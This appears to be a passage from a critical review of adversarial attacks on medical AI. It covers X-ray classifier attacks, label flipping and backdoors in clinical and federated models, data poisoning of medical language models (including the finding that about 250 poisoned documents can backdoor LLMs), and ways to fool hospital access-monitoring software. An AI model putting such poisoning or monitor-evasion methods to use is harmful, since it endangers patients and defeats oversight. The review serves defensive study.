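On NIH images, the NIH model kept the correct first choice more than eight times as often as the CheXpert model, but when the top three choices were counted, the PadChest model ranked first instead. On PadChest images, the MIMIC model did best on first choices, while the NIH model was second-worst on first choices and worst on the top three. A buyer who saw results for only one set of images and one measure could therefore justify buying any of several models, depending on which set and measure they saw.

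Which model design did better also depended on the dataset. When the team trained a ResNet on the combined data, its first choices were better than the DenseNet's on PadChest images but worse on the other two sets.

The table does not fully support some of the team's general statements. They describe CheXpert images as the most vulnerable for every model except the NIH one, but judged by first choices, this is true of only three of the six models. They also conclude that mixing collections makes models less robust. The combined model's first choices were poor, but it had the best average top-three score in the transfer tests.

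### Attacks aimed at unlikely diagnoses

For the unequal harm of errors, the team uses the NIH labels to work out which diseases rarely appear together. Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) often occurs with atelectasis (a partly deflated lung), but seldom with pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). For each disease $i$, they compile a list of weights $C(i)$, in which a high weight marks a disease that rarely accompanies it. The attack takes the model's original first choice $\hat{y}^{*}$ and pushes the scores towards the diseases with high weights. The risk is then the weighted sum of the attacked scores:

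$$\text{risk} = f_\theta(\hat{x}) \cdot C(\hat{y}^{*})$$

In a made-up example, three diseases have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the model scores them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the risk is 0.25. If an attack swaps the first and last scores, the risk rises to 0.65, because the model now gives its highest score to the least plausible co-occurring disease.

Under this attack, the NIH model's first-choice accuracy was 2.69%, compared with 13.78% under the ordinary attack. The RSNA model's accuracy fell to zero. By the risk measure, the NIH model was the safest of the six, at 0.17 or 0.18, and the PadChest model was the least safe, at up to 0.28. The paper does not report the risk values before the attack, so it is unclear how much of that risk the attack added.

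How often two diseases occur together is also only a rough guide to harm. Diseases that often occur together may still need different treatments, and a doctor may catch a bizarre answer sooner than a plausible one. The measure also starts from the model's own first choice, so if that choice was wrong, the weights describe the wrong disease. Still, the measure covers something that success rates leave out, and clinicians could improve the weights by rating how bad each confusion would be.

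Yet another model did best on standard error measures. The RSNA model had the lowest squared error under this attack, although none of its first choices were correct. Most of the 18 diseases are absent from any one image, so a model that gives them all low scores will have a small average error even if it misses the one that is present.

### The missing score without an attack

Readers can attribute a low score to an attack only if they know the score without it. Finlayson and colleagues reported both scores in 2018, so the drop was clear. Ghamizi and colleagues report only an average AUC above 0.79 for their models without an attack, and give no k-accuracy for unaltered images.

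The AUC cannot substitute for k-accuracy, because it compares different patients' scores for the same disease, while k-accuracy compares one patient's scores for different diseases. Suppose a model flags a common disease at scores above 0.6 and a rare one at scores above 0.1. A patient with only the rare disease scores 0.4 for the common one and 0.3 for the rare one. The model correctly flags only the rare disease, but its first-choice accuracy for this patient is zero because the common disease has the higher score. The team notes that each disease has its own best threshold, yet it ranks the raw scores. A useful model could therefore have low k-accuracy even without an attack.

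Images with few diseases cause another problem. Each reference label is 1 or 0, so a patient with a single disease has one 1 and 17 zeros. The formula still uses three reference diseases, and the paper gives no rule for choosing the other two. If the choice is arbitrary, a model that always ranks the real disease first would average only about 41% on the top three. For an image with no disease, all three reference diseases are arbitrary. Such images are common. Of the NIH images that Rafferty and Rajan selected for their own study, 69% had no finding. Unless Ghamizi and colleagues left such images out, the scores on unattacked images must have been low.

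In their transfer tests, the NIH model's first choice was correct 13.78% of the time when the attack was computed on that model, and between 15.66% and 15.81% when it was computed on one of the five others. The CheXpert model scored between 1.31% and 1.62% whichever model the attack was computed on. Bortsova and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of surrogate model made a large difference. One explanation is that the small changes to the images transfer almost perfectly between hospitals. A simpler one is that the transferred attacks did very little, and that the NIH model's first choice was correct only about 16% of the time without any attack.

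The attack on unlikely diagnoses provides some evidence of damage to the NIH model. Its accuracy fell by 11 percentage points between two attacks on the same kind of images, so at least one attack must have had an effect. There is no such evidence for the CheXpert model, because its first-choice accuracy fell only from 1.62% to 1.19% and its top-three accuracy rose.

The team's results do not prove its claim that earlier reports of 100% success on chest X-rays are "far from true". Finlayson and colleagues allowed a change at least twice as large, asked a yes-or-no question and measured plain accuracy, so both results could be correct.

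Later studies differ on whether they report baseline accuracy. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) plots accuracy on X-rays against the attack budget, starting at zero, so a reader can see each model's accuracy before the attack and how much it lost. Curl and colleagues, whose networks had no medical training, again leave out the baseline for CheXpert images. Their attacks transferred between convolutional networks 52.8% of the time and between vision transformers 100% of the time. They attribute the difference to the images having several labels, but the transformers may have been wrong about every image before the attack.

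### A stronger attack that did less damage

In one test, Ghamizi and colleagues increased the perturbation budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255. Top-three accuracy fell from 34.56% to 13%, as expected, but first-choice accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%.

No model can really become more robust as the attacker gets more freedom. Every image allowed under a small budget $\epsilon_1$ is also allowed under a larger budget $\epsilon_2$, so for the best possible attack

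$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_2} \operatorname{acc}_k(x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_1} \operatorname{acc}_k(x+\delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed worse images that it was free to use. The team suspects that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. They did test up to 50 steps and found little change after five, but only at the smallest budget, where the problem is least likely to appear.

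PGD may also have been optimizing something other than the first choice. It raises the total loss over all 18 diseases, and that total gives no priority to the first choice. A change that spoils the scores of ten minor findings can raise the loss while leaving the main finding on top, or even moving it there. At the larger budget, both results were close to the 5.6% for the first choice and 16.7% for the top three that random answers would give, which would fit an attack that scrambles the scores without targeting the correct disease.

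Other results in the same paper also suggest that its attacks were weak. An attacker who can see the target model should do at least as well as one who works from a surrogate, but for the CheXpert, RSNA and combined models, the attack computed on the target left more first choices correct than any transferred attack did. The attack on unlikely diagnoses also reduced the NIH model's accuracy more than the ordinary attack, which was designed only to lower accuracy. The paper does not state the budget for the attack on unlikely diagnoses, and a larger budget could explain part of the difference. The robust accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits, since a better attack might succeed on images where these attacks failed.

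*GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with the same lead researcher, shows how large the error can be. It tested defended models on small everyday pictures. One model classified 39% of attacked pictures correctly under ten steps of PGD, 62% under an attack called FAB, and 27% under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. A second model, which had also learned to recognise how a picture was rotated, fell from 36% under PGD to 14% under AutoAttack. With PGD alone, the two models would have seemed about equally robust.

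*GAT* also reports a large improvement on CheXpert images, and this time gives the AUC both with and without an attack. Teaching a defended model to predict the patient's sex as well as atelectasis raised its AUC for atelectasis under attack from 0.59 to 0.83. The AutoAttack results are for everyday pictures, so this gain might not all survive a stronger attack on X-rays. Some more recent papers include that check. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, uses AutoAttack to confirm that its adversarially trained models are more robust, and separately tests models on blurred, noisy and compressed images.

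### Moving a model to another hospital without any attack

Rafferty and Rajan made the comparison between hospitals that the 2023 study lacked, but they did not test any attacks. They trained seven network designs on each of four X-ray collections and tested every model on all four. To make the tests comparable, they used only X-rays taken from back to front and six labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, enlarged heart, lung cancer, fluid around the lungs and no finding. The table shows the AUC for DenseNet-161, a larger relative of the network that Ghamizi and colleagues used.

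| Trained on | CheXpert images | MIMIC images | NIH images | PadChest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| NIH | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

The NIH model's AUC fell from 0.921 on images from its own source to 0.516 on Stanford's, barely better than chance. The change of hospital alone reduced performance about as much as Bortsova and colleagues' transfer attacks on chest models did.

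The models may have relied on image features unrelated to disease. Rafferty and Rajan trained another network to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Scanners, text printed on the image and each hospital's contrast adjustments all leave traces, and so does treatment. Many MIMIC patients were in intensive care, and a model can learn to associate a breathing tube with a severe diagnosis. Such shortcuts stop working where the tubes or the contrast settings differ.

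Alert thresholds transferred even less well. The team set each threshold on data from the same source as the model's training data, then left it unchanged for the other datasets, as a hospital might with a purchased product. Averaged over the disease labels, a ResNet-50 trained on NIH images flagged 99.9% of the MIMIC images that showed a given disease and 99.9% of those that did not. Such a model is unusable, but its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, would look excellent if reported alone.

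The size of these losses is uncertain because the team trained each combination only once. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of hospitals matters more than the network design, but for some pairs the design mattered a great deal. Models trained on MIMIC scored from 0.485 to 0.860 on PadChest images. One network trained on CheXpert scored higher on PadChest (0.880) than on CheXpert's own images (0.816). PadChest may contain easier cases or more accurate labels, so a score from another hospital can depend on its patients and record-keeping as well as the model.

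Given these results, the attack, the unfamiliar images and the labels may all contribute when a CheXpert model in the 2023 ranking scores badly on attacked NIH images. Separating them would take four scores for each model, with and without the attack at both its training hospital and the new one. If the model already ranks patients at random at the new hospital, there is very little performance left for an attacker to damage, so a small drop doesn't show whether the model is robust.

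*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) trained defended models on CheXpert and tested them on 22,433 X-rays from the NIH collection, to check that the defence had not made them fit only one source. On the NIH X-rays, models that kept separate internal statistics for ordinary and altered images did better than models with conventional adversarial training. This shows that the design of a defence can affect ordinary diagnosis at a second hospital, which testing only on data from the first would not reveal.

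More recent attack studies have mostly addressed other questions. *CoRPA* (2025) reports scores on both original and attacked images for seven network designs, but all the images come from MIMIC, a dataset from one Boston hospital. Its attack changes clinical concepts and generates a new X-ray from them. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* similarly examines whether an attacked image can remain a plausible X-ray. Neither repeats the comparison across hospitals. The Scopus database lists only two citations of Ghamizi and colleagues, so few researchers seem to have pursued their questions.

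## Corrupted training data in patient records, heart traces and medical text

The attacks on X-ray models altered images given to an already trained model. Poisoning corrupts the training data, so it can harm patients whose own records nobody touched. Chang and colleagues ran several poisoning experiments alongside their survey. For their backdoors, they assumed a criminal had broken into a hospital's data storage and could alter part of the training data and some later patients' data, but did not know the model's design or parameters.

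### Values that can and cannot change

An attacker can add faint noise to every pixel of an X-ray because no single pixel has to have a particular value, but the values in patient records are more constrained. One of Chang and colleagues' models used 17 measures from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die. If an attacker added image-style noise to such a record, the patient's height would change from hour to hour and their sex might take a value between male and female. A very simple check would catch this. The team therefore altered only numerical measurements that vary during a stay, such as blood pressure. The survey also describes an earlier attack by Joe and colleagues on a model for intensive-care admissions. They had also concluded that changes to a record must account for its mix of data types to go unnoticed.

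Such limits leave the attacker with fewer values to change, as fixing the patient's age did in the small risk score. They also make backdoors harder to hide, because a backdoor is meant to work only on records that contain the attacker's pattern. If the pattern consists of ordinary blood pressures and heart rates, some patients will have similar values by chance. The model will produce wrong results for them too, and staff may notice. A pattern that never occurs in real patients avoids these accidental matches, but a plausibility check is more likely to catch it.

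The team's rule was fairly loose because it left fixed values unchanged but did not preserve the relations between measurements. For example, a patient's mean blood pressure has to lie between the systolic and diastolic values. Altering each number separately can break that relation even if every number looks normal by itself. The experiment did not include checks for such errors, so it shows what the models would learn from the altered records but not whether a hospital's software would have accepted them.

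### Labels changed at random

The simplest poisoning attack changes outcome labels without using a pattern. Chang and colleagues took MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012, and switched the recorded outcome between survival and death for a share of patients chosen at random. They trained six kinds of model on the altered data and repeated each trial five times. The table shows the percentage of test patients whose outcome each model predicted correctly.

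| Model | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 11.5 |
| Logistic regression | 88.5 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 19.1 |
| Decision tree | 86.5 | 77.6 | 62.8 | 48.2 |
| Neural network | 89.8 | 87.5 | 80.9 | 42.3 |
| Random forest | 91.2 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 42.0 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 90.4 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 20.3 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, only the decision tree lost much accuracy. A little algebra explains why the others held up. Suppose a patient's true probability of dying is $p$ and the attacker flips a share $\rho$ of all labels. Among patients like this one, the share recorded as dead becomes

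$$\tilde{p} = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,(1-p) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,p$$

If 10% of the labels are flipped, a risk of 70% becomes 66% and a risk of 20% becomes 26%. Both stay on the same side of 50%, so a model that learned these risks exactly would still make the same yes-or-no predictions. If half the labels are flipped, every patient's recorded risk is 50% and the labels contain no information. A decision tree loses accuracy at lower flip rates because it splits patients into ever smaller groups, where one wrong label can change the prediction. A random forest averages many trees, which cancels much of this error.

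However, accuracy probably makes the models look better than they were. The support vector machine scored 88.5% on clean data and 11.5% when half the labels were wrong. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model predicted survival for everyone in the first case and death for everyone in the second. This would also fit the database, where roughly 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death. If so, the model trained on clean data never identified a dying patient, and random errors could hardly damage it.

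Flipped labels can also cause harm that accuracy does not measure. By the formula, when 10% of labels are flipped, a patient with a true risk of 2% appears to have a risk of 11.6%, and no patient appears to have a risk below 10%. A ward that reviews every patient above 10% would have to review all of them, even though the model's yes-or-no accuracy had not changed. Comparing predicted risks with actual death rates would reveal the problem.

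Blind corruption had a similarly small effect in the team's experiment on abdominal CT scans, in which a model outlined organs. When 10% of the training scans had damaged outlines, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones fell by 0.03, to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chang and colleagues consider much higher shares impractical. For the mortality models, even 10% would mean thousands of false outcomes. Most would be living patients recorded as dead, and later appointments and bills would contradict many of those entries.

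### Backdoors in mortality models and heart traces

A backdoor attack can need far fewer corrupted records than random errors would to change a model's predictions. Random errors push the model in different directions and partly cancel out, but every corrupted record in a backdoor attack links the same pattern to the same answer, and clean records rarely contradict that link. When Chang and colleagues corrupted 1% of the training data for a logistic regression model that predicted mortality, the backdoor succeeded 94.05% of the time and had little effect on predictions for ordinary records.

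That number is hard to interpret without a comparison. The paper does not report which outcome the backdoor was meant to produce, or how often an uncorrupted model predicted that outcome on the same altered records. If the intended outcome was survival, a model that predicts survival for nearly everyone would score well without a backdoor. The success rate rose as the team corrupted more records, which suggests that the corruption had an effect, but the size of that effect is unclear.

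The heart-trace experiment is more convincing. It used 8,528 short electrocardiograms (ECGs) from a public competition and the 13-layer network that won it. The network sorts traces into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat), other rhythms and noise. The attacker wanted it to report atrial fibrillation whenever a trace contained the chosen pattern, which could cause false alarms. The attack never worked with 1% of the training traces corrupted. With 5% corrupted, it succeeded 97.67% of the time, while accuracy on clean traces fell from 85.08% to 83.05%.

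A hospital might not notice a two-point drop in accuracy. On a test set of 850 traces, chance alone would often shift accuracy by more than a point. The drop could also have an innocent cause, such as a new batch of patients.

To use the backdoor, the attacker must still get the pattern into a later patient's trace. The team added it to stored recordings, so it did not pass through the filters in a working heart monitor. To show how well hidden the pattern is, the paper includes one altered trace that looks much like a normal one. A test with cardiologists would be stronger evidence. If an alarm led to a second recording, the pattern would be missing unless the attacker altered that recording too.

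Clinical language models, which learn from the text in patient records, also seem vulnerable to backdoors, at least when the attacker can alter both the training records and the later input. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on four such models, which had been adapted to clinical work with MIMIC-III data. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, and the models kept their accuracy on clean records.

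### When hospitals train a model together

Hospitals that cannot share patient data can still build a shared model through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which combines them. Chang and colleagues simulated this with the heart traces and 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, a random fifth of the participants took part, and the server simply averaged their contributions. Without an attack, the shared model classified 70.2% of traces correctly.

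The next table shows the results when some participants had corrupted data. The third column is the product of the first two, assuming all participants held equal amounts of data.

| Participants affected | Traces corrupted at each | Share of all traces | Accuracy on clean traces | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 63.1% | 22.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 60.3% | 42.3% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 63.0% | 60.3% |
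| 30% | 10% | 3% | 71.1% | 24.2% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| 30% | 40% | 12% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 63.9% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 61.1% | 47.9% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Corrupting 5% of the heart traces gave the attack a 97.67% success rate when the network trained on all the traces in one place, but only 17.0% when the corrupted traces were spread over half the participants. The attack was also easier to notice in most of the distributed trials, because accuracy on clean traces fell by up to ten points.

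Attack success rose with the share of data corrupted at each participant but not with the number of participants affected, although the team writes that it rose consistently with both. Accuracy on clean traces also fluctuated, and in two of the nine trials it was slightly higher than without an attack, so differences of a few points between rows probably mean little. The set-up was also artificial, because each of the 100 participants had only about 85 of the 8,528 traces, and a real hospital would contribute far more.

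Averaging contributions does not reliably protect a shared model from backdoors. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated models that handle medical images and text, found that with one averaging method, backdoor attacks had success rates of up to 99.93% and 100% on two sets of medical images. With another way of combining contributions, success was 0% on a third set, but that method was highly vulnerable on one of the first two. A hospital group would have to test its chosen method on its own data.

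*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues that federated learning amplifies the risk. Chang and colleagues' results do not support this for attack success rates. The argument is stronger for detection, because no participant can inspect another's records and the group may never find out where a corrupted contribution came from.

### False statements in medical text

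Hospital staff have not seen the text that most language models learn from. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested how a small amount of false medical text affects these models. They used the Pile, a popular collection of training text that includes medical literature. A model attacked this way learns false claims and may repeat them to anyone who asks about the topic, even if the question contains no special pattern.

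In one experiment, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) with false text about vaccines. That is 0.001% of the total, or 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. An increase of this size falls far short of supporting the claim in the article's headline that the whole model "becomes compromised".

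Clinicians in this study judged harm from what the model wrote, so the result does not measure what would happen to patients. A doctor may recognise a false claim about a vaccine that a patient using the model alone might miss. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a summary for physicians, Carew gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Carew also notes that the team used only one training collection. It is unclear whether the 4.8% rise is in percentage points or relative to the original share of harmful answers. If that share had been 20%, it would rise to 24.8% in the first case and about 21% in the second.

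Even so, a strikingly small share of text had a measurable effect. Alber and colleagues tried to repair the damage by rewording the model's instructions and by training it further on examples of good answers, but TechSpot reports that neither worked.

### Why standard tests missed the damage

The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used. These benchmarks are sets of questions on many subjects, often in the style of medical exams. If five questions out of 1,000 concern vaccines and a corrupted model gets all five wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure what a model would write if a patient asked an open question.

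In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a general language model on false statements about the spleen and another on true statements, with everything else the same. On a broad benchmark of 14,042 questions, the first copy scored 8.0 percentage points below the original model. The second scored only 0.2 points higher than the first, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training itself. A hospital that compared a model only before and after an update might not be able to tell whether a lower score came from an attack or from ordinary training.

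Asking the model directly about the disputed fact is a better test, but it can still greatly overstate how often a false belief changes a decision. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught eight models false capital cities, then had them play a game in which a fixed program chose a city based on the model's yes-or-no answers. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, the program chose the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

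Direct questions can also miss the problem. In a trial with less false text, one small model still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 facts when asked directly, but those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which it switched from the right city to the false one. Recalling capitals is very different from making clinical decisions, but the result suggests that a test should include the task the model will perform. For example, the developer of a model that drafts vaccination advice should check that advice as well as the model's answers about vaccines.

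### Does the proportion matter, or the number?

Chang and colleagues assume that an attacker could rarely corrupt a high proportion of the training data. On that view, training on more data makes a hospital safer, because the attacker has to corrupt more of it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities* instead concludes from an analysis of 41 security studies that 100 to 500 corrupted samples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. In one of its hypothetical cases, an insider adds about 250 images to a million, or 0.025% of the total, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers.

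In Chang and colleagues' experiment on heart traces, the backdoor failed when 1% of the training data was corrupted and worked at 5%, or about 85 and 426 traces if the team trained on the whole collection. For a similar network trained on a million traces, an attacker would need between 10,000 and 50,000 corrupted traces if the proportion matters, but about 426 would still be enough if the number matters. The experiment cannot show which matters because the size of the dataset stayed the same, so the proportion and the number rose together.

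The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of corrupted documents, whatever the model's size, comes from general language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish, which failed with 100 corrupted documents and worked with 250 at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. The team saw the same pattern when it gave finished models further training. Later training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

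*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities* applies this finding to all the main kinds of medical AI, but little of its evidence comes from clinical models. All six rows in its table of attack results are labelled with a medical use, but the study conditions listed beside them are mostly standard language datasets, everyday images and simulations. Only the row on convolutional networks mentions medical data, as "some medical imaging datasets". The row on vision transformers cites a paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced that kind of network. The paper acknowledges that the fixed number still needs testing in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

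It attributes the fixed number of corrupted samples to repetition. Developers usually pass through the training data three to five times, so 250 corrupted samples are used 750 to 1,250 times in total. This cannot be the full explanation, because clean samples are repeated just as often and the proportion stays the same. A better explanation may be that clean data hardly ever contain the attacker's pattern. A million more ordinary heart traces would teach a network a lot about heartbeats but almost nothing about how to respond to that pattern.

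False medical claims differ in this respect because true text about the same topic contradicts them. The effect of a false claim about a vaccine may depend on how much accurate text about that vaccine the model is also trained on. A rare disease with few articles would then be easier to misrepresent than a common one, however large the whole collection. Alber and colleagues' result of 0.001% fits this idea but does not test it.

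For general damage to a model, the proportion does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. The loss of quality $\Delta$ roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If $a$ were 1, halving the corrupted share would halve the damage, and if $a$ were 2, it would cut the damage to a quarter. More clean data would therefore protect against this kind of attack. So the two sides of the dispute are partly talking about different attacks: Chang and colleagues made their remark about impractical proportions when discussing random corruption, while the fixed number comes from backdoors.

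The claim that large datasets give no protection against clinical backdoors is plausible but has not been tested directly. Researchers could test it with existing public data by keeping the number of corrupted heart traces at, say, 250 and training on 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 clean ones. Until someone does, hospitals should not rely on dataset size for protection. They also should not assume that 250 corrupted records would compromise every model, since 85 had no effect on the heart-trace network.

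Far fewer poisoned documents may also reach a model than an attacker tries to add. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted web text would survive developers' usual collection and filtering. Only 5.5% of the pages captured with planted text passed the filters, and an attempt's overall chance of success was 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts, which the team considers feasible with automation. The filters were not designed to detect attacks, so this loss is partly luck. Hospital records do not pass through web filters, and an employee who enters data as part of the job may need far fewer attempts.

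### Checking where data came from and screening what the model writes

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* considers it impractical and far too expensive to have experts read all the training data. At 500 tokens per article, 100 billion tokens make 200 million articles. One person reading an article a minute, day and night, would need about 380 years.

Provenance checks are cheaper. The developer records where each item came from, who added or changed it and when, and can then examine an unusual source more closely or retrain the model without it. Hospital data suit these checks because many facts are stored in more than one system. A program can compare recorded deaths with later appointments, and a laboratory value in the training data with the laboratory's own copy. This would catch many crude changes, but not a false diagnosis that an employee enters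 through the normal software, because the record's origin would be legitimate.

Privacy rules make some of these checks harder. According to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities*, American and European law allow hospitals to analyse records for security under certain conditions, but most hospitals avoid searching for anomalies across identifiable patients because of the legal risk. It also warns that building a model in-house does not remove the risk of poisoning, because the hospital's own staff can still corrupt the data and developers often start from a pretrained model whose training data they cannot inspect.

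The same paper proposes comparing several different models and investigating when their disagreements change, for instance when one model suddenly disagrees with the others about a particular group of patients. The idea makes sense if the models learned from separate data, because an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. If they share a corrupted source, they may agree on the wrong answer. New treatments and patient groups also cause disagreement. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the proposal in a hospital or worked out its cost.

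Alber and colleagues instead screen what the model writes. Their program picks out medical terms in an answer and checks the stated relations between them against a knowledge graph, a database of established links between diseases, drugs and treatments. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from corrupted models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. The program runs on ordinary computers without access to the model's parameters, so a hospital could use it with a product it has bought.

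Catching 91.9% of harmful answers is a good result, but a hospital also needs to know how many harmless answers the screen would flag. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the screen would catch about 92. If it also flagged 5% of the 9,900 harmless answers, staff would have to review another 495, and only about one warning in six would be right. The share of warnings that are false would depend on how often the model makes harmful statements and how up to date the database is. With an outdated database, the screen might flag a correct statement about a new drug. It might also miss a false dose if the database lists only which drugs treat which diseases.

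*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends combining several measures, including tests with deliberate misinformation, comparison with medical databases and checks on the origin of documents that a model retrieves while answering. These checks matter because a model can repeat false text from a retrieved document even if all its training data was sound.

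## An attack on hospital record monitoring that assumed too much access

In Chang and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the criminal had already broken into the hospital's data storage. Many attack papers start from similar access, and in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ask how the attacker would have gained it. Their main example is *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, in which Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023) showed that an employee could fool hospital software that looks for staff who open patient records without a good reason. Eykholt and colleagues accept the result but doubt that a real employee could repeat it. They are probably right, although their supporting calculation is rougher than it looks.

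### Why hospitals record access instead of blocking it

Most hospitals let staff open far more records than they need. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) explain that detailed access rules are hard to maintain because residents and medical students can change departments as often as once a week, and that rules that are too strict can interfere with patient care. Hospitals therefore keep an access log of who opened which record and when, and check it for misuse afterwards.

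Unauthorised access to medical records is often reported, but none of the reports cited here mentions an attempt to fool a detection model. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had received over 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations in 2026 by 12 November (*UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). About 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened a seriously injured child's records without proper justification (SC Media, *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access*, 2026). In Washington state, 23 hospital security guards allegedly used their ordinary logins to view the records of 419 patients (The Hospitalist, 2023).

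Hospital access logs are too long for anyone to read in full. One week at the University of Michigan Health System produced about 4.5 million entries. Fabbri and LeFevre matched entries to reasons stored elsewhere in the hospital's database, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record, and could explain over 94% of them. That rate would still leave up to 270,000 entries a week unexplained. The models that Xu and colleagues attacked represent the log as a network of staff and patients, and flag unusual links for review.

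### What the attacker had to know

The attacker in this study is a hospital employee who wants to open one patient's record without the software flagging it. To disguise this target access, the employee also opens other records as cover. Xu and colleagues tested the attack on a year of logs from a major hospital.

Eykholt and colleagues object to two assumptions. The first is that the employee has white-box access to the detection model. Xu and colleagues argued that an attacker can work out a model's details by querying it, but IT staff normally run such software, and doctors and nurses cannot query it. A request for access would look odd, and so would the many queries that followed. The second assumption is that the employee knows all or part of the access log from their own patients and from watching colleagues.

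When the attacker knew the whole log, the target access escaped detection 77% of the time and the covering accesses 100% of the time. With partial knowledge, the rate for the target access fell only to 70%, but the rate for the covering accesses fell to 25%. The same employee made all of these accesses, so an investigator who followed up a flag on a covering access could look through the employee's other accesses and find the target. The attacker therefore needs every access to go unnoticed, and the chance of that fell from 77% to at most 25%.

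Even these figures apply only to an attacker whose beliefs about the log are all correct. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the experiments did not include an attacker who had guessed wrongly about coworkers' accesses.

White-box access may matter less than the critique suggests. Xu and colleagues found that their attack also transferred between detection algorithms, so an employee might prepare it on a surrogate. But building the surrogate would still require log data, which an ordinary employee lacks. Xu and colleagues judged poisoning more strictly. It failed unless the attacker had capabilities they called unrealistic, such as adding over 10,000 accesses to the training data. Knowing tens of thousands of other people's accesses does not seem more realistic.

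### How much of the log one employee can see

Eykholt and colleagues used arithmetic to check the assumption about the log. A week in the dataset contains 82,498 accesses on average, and they take partial knowledge to mean 30% of them, or about 24,749. A physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140, leaving about 24,609 to work out by other means. (The paper's figure of 24,649 is a slip that does not affect the argument.) The physician would have to know everything that about 176 equally busy colleagues had opened that week.

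The sum treats each patient as one access, which is doubtful. The figure of 20 patients comes from a survey of 8,774 American physicians that counted office and hospital encounters, not how often anyone opened a record (Becker's Hospital Review, *Most physicians burned out, overworked and 8 other survey findings*). In *How are medical students using the Electronic Health Record (EHR)?*, Chi, Bentley and colleagues (2019) examined hospital logs at Stanford and found that senior hospital doctors opened a median of 16 charts a day but logged 701 actions, while interns opened 10 charts and logged 1,817. At that rate, an intern would log about 12,700 actions in seven days, more than half of the 24,749.

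However, that comparison mixes two ways of counting. In *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) counted 2,840,249 actions on the records of 382 patients in one newborn intensive care unit over four months. That is over 160,000 a week, about twice the 82,498 weekly accesses in Xu and colleagues' data for a major hospital. An access in Xu and colleagues' data must therefore be a much coarser measure than a single click.

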